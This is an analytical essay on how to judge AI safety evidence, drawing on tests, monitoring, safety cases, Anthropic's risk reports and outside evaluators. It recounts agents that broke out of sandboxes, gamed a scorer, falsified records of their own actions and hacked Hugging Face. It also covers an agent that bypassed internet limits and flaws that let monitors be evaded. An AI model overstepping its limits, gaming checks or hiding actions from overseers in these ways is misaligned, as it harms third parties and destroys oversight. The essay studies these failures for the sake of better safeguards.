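A single failure can refute a general claim of safety. Astra's 2 attacks in 500 runs disprove the claim that it always respects an explicit limit on internet use, at least in a simulation. Passing a test supports only a claim about the version and situations tested, and that claim is stronger if the test has detected the fault in another model. OpenAI's decoy test detected it in Sol, which failed more than half the time.

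Extending the claim to a more capable model is much riskier. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack in AISI's simulation, but Astra, two models later, did so in 29.2% of runs, so GPT-5.5's record would have been a poor guide to its successors. Ability changed just as abruptly. OpenAI's best public model failed against Zero Energy, but the next generation beat it in every completed run.

More capable models can misbehave in new ways, and testers have to think of those ways before they can test for them. AISI based its simulation on attacks that earlier models had attempted, and it calls finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, and that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (quoted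 in Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

Tests are weakest as evidence about superintelligence. A superintelligent system would by definition be better than its testers at recognising a simulation, and Astra can already find mistakes in testers' simulations.

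## Evidence from incidents and monitoring

Incidents show what AI systems do on real computers when nobody has set up the opportunity for them. The most informative so far is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began during a test, but the agents broke into systems whose owners had no part in the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

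OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each required an agent to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI meant them to have no internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

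Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents later discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise started leaving notes in a shared service that supplied the sandboxes with software. Other agents found the notes and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack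 were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours the agents found how to produce the correct flags without doing the exercises. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents agreed to experiments that risked ruining their own exercise. As part of this effort, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked.

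About 700 agents took part between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a separate technical report from OpenAI. The agents didn't need to do any of this even to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

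In the transcripts the investigators read, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% made the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

### How long people took to notice

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack:

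- 12 May: an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: agents got onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- 5 July: responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
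- 8 July: agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack, without knowing who was responsible.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a week after it ended, and only because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own network. The first accounts were more favorable to OpenAI. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reported that both companies had caught the activity at the same time.

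Even after the last alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, responders did not begin shutting down the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine running the shared software service. The episode was still not a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could end it without great difficulty once they understood it.

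People had seen the misconduct in May and June, but those who could have stopped it either didn't know about it or didn't understand its importance. Monitoring improves control only if somebody acts on the findings.

### What the investigation could establish

METR and Redwood's account of what the agents did is well supported. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

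Other conclusions are less certain. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. That analysis often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that some of it was deliberately false.

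### Incidents at other companies

Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. The model had internet access because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits in tests by two outside partners. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR considers these incidents similar to the Hugging Face case.

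METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from a February and March 2026 review that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The problem therefore extends beyond one company's sandbox, though the severity varies greatly and most of these incidents did far less harm than the July attack.

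### Misaligned agents or careless engineering

The Hugging Face agents were misaligned in the sense used here, because they did things their instructions prohibited. People disagree about the cause and about whether better engineering would be enough to prevent it from happening again.

In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objects that describing this as an AI acting on its own shifts blame away from the company, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". A good deal of evidence supports his view. OpenAI set impossible exercises, resumed testing after a serious breach, and did not use its existing tools for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University instead emphasises that the agents chose their target and planned the attack without human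 direction.

Testing different models under the same conditions helps separate these explanations. In OpenAI's later decoy test, Sol attacked the forbidden target in more than half its runs and Astra never did. If engineering alone were to blame, any capable model should misbehave about as often, so training evidently makes a difference. OpenAI's review of old training runs supports this. It found that one of the runs behind the research model had rewarded cheating, and that probing of forbidden systems became more common during that run.

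OpenAI found that the same models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. So the set-up matters a great deal too, and the best reading of the evidence is that both explanations are right. Repairing only the sandbox leaves in place a model that will look for the next gap. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, for this reason, researchers expect similar incidents even with better security.

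Researchers could also test how much of the problem came from the impossible tasks. They could give the research model only solvable exercises, or let it report a broken exercise without losing marks, and see whether it still tried to get out. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because OpenAI has restricted access to the model. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

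### What a quiet period is worth

One incident, like one failed test, is enough to refute a general claim. The July incident showed that OpenAI's sandboxes did not reliably contain its models. A period without known incidents is much weaker evidence for such a claim, because incidents may have gone undetected or unreported.

Suppose a company's agents cause *N* serious incidents a year on average. Its monitors detect a fraction *d* of them, and the company reports a fraction *r* of those it detects. The public then hears of *Ndr* incidents a year on average. If incidents occur independently, the probability of hearing about none is

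*e*^(−*Ndr*).

The chance of a year with no reported incidents falls to 5% when *N*, the expected number of serious incidents, is about 3/(*dr*), where *d* is the share of incidents the company detects and *r* is the share of those it reports. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/*n* rule for tests. If the company detects half its incidents and reports 80% of those, a year with no reports is compatible with an expected number of up to 7.5 serious incidents.

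| Share detected | Share of those reported | Incidents a year that silence cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 60 |
| 1% | 50% | 600 |

The effect on a regulator's opinion can be just as large. A regulator might think a company is equally likely to have five serious incidents a year or none. If 50% of incidents are detected and 80% of those are reported, a year with no reports lowers the probability that the company has five a year from 50% to about 12%. If 5% are detected and the reporting rate is the same, the probability falls only to about 45%.

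Regulators therefore need to know the detection rate. A company can estimate it by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. It can also compare two monitors that work independently. If one catches 40 incidents and the other 50, with 20 in common, the second caught half of the incidents the first caught, so it presumably caught half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 100, of which both monitors missed about 30. The true total is higher if both tend to miss the incidents that agents hide best.

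OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it introduced after the attack would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

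OpenAI's search of its records after July made it clearer how much companies can miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Cotra, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. If later models are better at hiding what they do, recorded incidents could become rarer even as more occur.

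### OpenAI's conditions for going on

On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the attack and early signs that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, and that the policy already committed it to a pause at that level.

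In OpenAI's new monitoring, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which study the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, a substantial amount that a competitor could save by skipping it.

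An incident on 20 September tested these rules. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, well inside the target. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped the run. They ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

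The questions were harmless and nobody reported damage, but the incident disproved one of the assumptions behind OpenAI's case for safety, that the model could not reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned that model's training, which already penalised such behaviour, and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

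That pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the faults and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort.

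These results are evidence of containment, but in August OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment". It did not announce what evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold in mid-September, and neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports whether it was among the runs that resumed in October. If it was, the evidence in their reports does not meet OpenAI's condition, because a well-contained model can still be badly aligned.

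### Learning from near misses

Aviation authorities collect reports of mistakes that harmed nobody. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. A similar failure happened within OpenAI, where what staff saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the July breach.

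The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report problems in confidence, and NASA removes their names and circulates warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it writes its own conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a report by METR and Redwood, wants AI investigators to have the same access and editorial independence, by law if companies will not grant it.

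Existing rules on AI incidents mostly concern serious harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, a provision that would plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Neither set of rules would clearly have covered the notes and internet access in May, when a report could have helped most.

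METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Companies will be reluctant to do this if every admission brings bad publicity. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern influenced some of their drafting, because they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. Confidential reporting would reduce the problem, as it has in aviation.

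Incident reporting is easier in aviation than in AI development because a pilot who makes a mistake usually knows about it and can report it, whereas an AI company learns what an agent did only if a monitor or a victim notices. Some discoveries also involve vulnerabilities at other companies. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes Altman as saying that it is up to the affected companies whether to disclose the ones OpenAI's agents have found.

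## Combining the evidence: safety cases and risk reports

Proofs, tests and incident records each support a narrow claim, but anyone deciding whether to use a model needs one conclusion based on all of them. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Regulations from 1992 require safety cases for British offshore installations, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had one drawn in a standard diagram notation.

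Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator bears the burden of proving that it has met the goal. That suits a new technology that doesn't yet have good detailed rules. But it works only if the regulator can tell a good argument from a bad one.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot break into a bank's network". Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. People who write safety cases usually divide a large claim into sub-claims, and they state the setting and assumptions on which the whole case depends.

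The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Suppose a model fails 50 hacking exercises and its developer concludes that it cannot break into a bank. The developer still has to explain why the exercises were no harder than a real bank's network, and why the results reflect the model's full ability. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published safety case template for AI, which went straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

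### Four arguments, and how long each lasts

In an influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but outside safeguards would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one despite the safeguards, but it will not.
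- Deference: people can no longer judge the system themselves, but a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe.

Inability arguments, which rest on a model not being capable enough to cause serious harm, are the first to stop working as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic still believed that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automated AI research. But it found that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that its safety case no longer depended on inability alone.

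Control arguments last longer, because a monitor or a locked network can contain a model that would otherwise be dangerous. Developers can test such safeguards by telling a model to attack them. But control arguments still assume that the model cannot defeat the safeguards, so they will also fail if models become capable enough.

A trustworthiness argument does not depend on the model being weak, so in principle it could apply to a superintelligence, but the evidence for it is hard to get. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, and the tools for reading a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to compensate.

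A deference argument relies on another model's judgment, so the developer would have to show that this adviser is honest and can judge a system that people cannot. That requires a trustworthiness argument about the adviser. For a superintelligence, a developer could probably use only trustworthiness and deference arguments, and the evidence for both is currently poor.

### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants to show that a new model will not cause a catastrophe during six months of internal use. Following Clymer and colleagues, it defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The model will run only on the company's computers, where it will write code and help with research. The company makes four sub-claims.

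| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways the model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or sabotaging safety research. | A search for dangers by staff and outside experts | The search has not missed a serious route. |
| **Weakest step:** the model cannot carry out sabotage without leaving signs of it. | Tests in which staff tell the model to hide sabotage from a monitor | The model tries its best in these tests. |
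| Monitors and access limits would stop an attempt before it did irreversible harm. | Staged attempts, nearly all of which the safeguards stop | Real attempts resemble the staged ones. |
| The model is unlikely to make an attempt. | Tests of its behaviour, and monitored use of earlier models | The model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. |

The argument connecting the sub-claims is that a catastrophe would require the model to attempt something harmful, hide it and get past the safeguards. So if the company has found every route to catastrophe, it seems to need only one of the other three sub-claims to be true.

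The sub-claims depend on one another. A model that can hide sabotage can also hold back in the staged attempts, making the safeguards look better than they are, and it can behave well whenever it suspects a test. If the company is wrong about hidden sabotage, much of its evidence for the last two sub-claims is also invalid. The company could strengthen this step by training a copy of the model to hide sabotage and asking a separate team to catch it. Success would show that the team can detect that kind of hiding, though a model might learn other kinds.

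### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a company has two safeguards, and each misses one attempt in ten. The chance that an attempt gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the safeguards are independent, the second still misses one in ten of the attempts that get past the first, so both miss one attempt in 100. If the second misses half of the attempts that get past the first, both miss one in 20, five times as many.

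A company that tests each safeguard separately can't tell these situations apart, because the second safeguard would still miss one attempt in ten overall if it missed half of the attempts that got past the first and about 5.6% of the rest. The company has to run both safeguards on the same attempts and count how many get past both. In 1,000 staged attempts, it should expect about 10 if the safeguards are independent and about 50 if the second misses half of the attempts that get past the first.

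Adding layers can therefore help much less than it appears to. Four independent safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten would together miss one in 10,000. But if each safeguard after the first misses half of the attempts that reach it, the four together miss one in 80.

In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan for four layers of protection against misuse: limits on access, filters that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. It expected to learn of these workarounds from the monitoring or from outsiders it pays to find flaws. The last two layers were therefore not independent, because if the monitoring missed an attack, the rapid response would happen only if the outsiders found it.

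A company can reduce this dependence by choosing safeguards that work in different ways. For example, a misleading explanation might fool a monitor that is itself a language model, but it would have no effect on a computer with no network connection.

The arithmetic also holds only if every safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. They could not stop anything in those conversations, however accurately Anthropic had measured their error rate.

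### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public attempts to argue that a company's models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models acting on their own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then introduced regular reports in a new version of its safety policy. It published the first of these, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and plans to issue one every three to six months.

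The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers the situation on 15 July. Its main subjects are Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used both models heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The part on misalignment considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic makes eight claims:

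1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight deliberately and unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that it does not know about, and that affects the models' behaviour across many situations, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low.
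5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to particular situations.
6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from widespread unknown misalignment.
7. The analysis of possible routes is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone has created on purpose is low.

The claim about covert capabilities has the same role as the weakest step in the invented safety case. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence for it is that the models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also lists as a limitation of its report that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

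The other limitations are that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. These admissions make the report more useful, because a regulator can see which assumptions to investigate first.

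Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence about widespread unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the training these models received, and tests of the models themselves. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

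Combining evidence like this is reasonable if the four kinds are largely independent. Suppose a regulator initially gives misalignment a 50% probability, and each kind of evidence would, on its own, divide the odds by three. The probability falls to about 1.2% if the four kinds are independent, but only to 25% if they all depend so completely on one assumption that the last three add nothing. A plausible shared assumption is that misalignment would have left visible signs, since both experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones rely on it.

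Dependence is also a problem for the claim that Anthropic could prevent harm from widespread unknown misalignment. thezvi rejects this claim, arguing that such misalignment could exist only if Anthropic's tests had missed it, in which case Anthropic would probably not have defended against it either. Anthropic is only modestly confident in the claim, but its safeguards need to work when its other methods have failed.

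Thezvi also doubts that the list of routes is sufficient. Anthropic knew which eight dangers it would have to address, so good answers on those are weak evidence about dangers that nobody listed. The part on misalignment focuses on deliberate harm by a model, but much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of agents trying to score well. Thezvi is also concerned about monitoring, pointing out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and hacked real websites in three cases, and that the company discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

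Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It thought its arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but chose "low" because of the uncertainty. Thezvi leaned towards "medium". The report doesn't strictly define these ratings, so nobody can tell from the evidence alone which one is right.

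The August report also contains a review in which Claude raised a concern that training may have taught the models to do well in the company's own tests. This is an early form of deference to an AI adviser, but only a weak one, because Claude was reviewing a report on its own family of models. The objection is still useful, since people can check it without trusting Claude.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

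METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Because the reviewers had so little access, they could test Anthropic's reasoning much better than its evidence.

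METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more information. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by somewhat less than that.

The disagreement has practical consequences, because Anthropic plans to complete several safeguards by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious security projects and AI analysis of the records of all critical development work. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it had not crossed the threshold either, and thezvi objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor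 of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's rating for misalignment remained "low".

An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide range does not prove that Anthropic was wrong. But a developer that bears the burden of proof should have to show that it is below a warning threshold, and METR's range makes that hard. In mid-October, three weeks before METR published its review of the section on automated research, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's.

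### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the system card, which covers a single model. The GPT-6 Astra card contains more detailed measurements of behaviour than Anthropic's eight claims, including direct comparisons with an earlier model. But to judge whether OpenAI as a whole is safe enough, a reader has to combine its cards with its policies and its accounts of incidents. Anthropic's format makes that overall argument explicit. It also covers models the company doesn't release, which matters because a model could sabotage research without being released.

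Feakins and colleagues note that Google's safety framework also includes safety cases. The framework's standard for going ahead is an "acceptable level" of risk, which is no more precise than Anthropic's "low".

Companies are easier to compare through a single outside assessment than through their own reports, because none of them can choose a question that suits it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month and considered the same danger at each: agents inside the company operating without its permission.

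### When the paperwork replaces the safety

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that only confirms what its authors already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe.

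AI companies are even more tempted to do this, because their own employees write the risk reports on models the companies want to use. Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They believe Greenblatt's criticism applies to the way AI researchers have adapted the method, which often amounts to justifying a finished model. This answers only part of the criticism, because the Nimrod's safety case came from the established tradition they want AI developers to learn from.

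Feakins and colleagues would rebuild the AI safety case around a record of dangers that developers start before training. Developers would first try to remove each danger, then reduce it, and then document the risk that remains. For example, a company worried about biological weapons could leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add safeguards for requests that still get through. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Starting the record before training makes it harder to treat safety as a report written at the end.

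Lee and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that traditional safety cases assume engineers designed a system to a specification and that it will change little after approval. But AI developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Developers also often lack a correct answer to judge a system against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That comparison is weak evidence if nobody checked that the old arrangement was safe.

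They propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and apply them to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Templates would make it easier for reviewers to notice a missing argument and to compare companies. But an author can fill in a template as mechanically as any other form, so better structure alone will not prevent paper safety.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed too little from older industries, while Lee and colleagues think the older methods need changing, but both want a safety case that people keep revising as they learn more.

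Independent review is one remedy for an author's bias, because an author who knows that a critic will publish objections has a reason to correct weak arguments. Before the August report, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one, and described how its two reviews differed.

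Clymer and colleagues suggest also having someone write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection rules out using a risk case alongside a safety case. A separate team assigned to find the most likely route to disaster would look for evidence that the people writing the safety case have little reason to seek.

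Stating doubts also helps if they affect the conclusion. Anthropic raised its rating because of uncertainty, but thezvi complains that in several places the company accepts an objection and leaves its conclusion unchanged. Authors could avoid this by stating beside each claim what observation would make them withdraw it and what they would then stop doing.

Those commitments matter if developers update the safety case when monitoring contradicts it. When an agent at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026, monitoring showed within minutes that an assumption in the company's case for safety was false. A safety case not linked to monitoring would have kept that assumption until its next edition.

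## Evidence that the rules themselves work: auditors, limits and verification

A sound safety case for one company's model doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model at another company, so people also need evidence about the regime, the whole set of rules, institutions and checks that governs AI development. A regime has to detect danger, decide what to do, enforce that decision, and cover everyone who could build a dangerous system. People could test each of these abilities before a crisis.

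| Task | A test of whether the regime can do it |
|---|---|
| Notice danger | A company hides records of an invented incident among its real ones, and outside evaluators find them. |
| Decide what to do | Several officials read the rules, work out separately what a company must do in an invented case, and agree. |
| Make the decision stick | The government orders a shutdown drill without warning, and the system stops in the time allowed. |
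| Cover everyone | One country hides some chips, and another country's inspectors find them. |

The regime fails if any one of its four tasks fails. If each succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all four succeed together only about 66% of the time. Most of the evidence available by December 2026 was less direct than these tests.

### Noticing danger: evaluators inside the companies

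In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Evaluators had previously worked with whatever the companies agreed to provide. For its pilot report in the spring, METR got access to four companies' most capable internal models and to those models' unedited chains of thought.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom.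 For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, can study only a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

As of mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, shows that deep access can help evaluators learn things they could not see from outside. METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

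But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Thezvi concludes that neither company has fully given employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

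Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that regulators station examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that has a legal right to see the bank's records and can order it to change, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish what it finds. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the companies choose their evaluators and could replace a critical one with a milder one.

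Banks also get far more examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, or more than 5,000 for each of METR's six evaluators. The evaluators cannot watch everything, but the study of research speed suggests that they can investigate a chosen question well.

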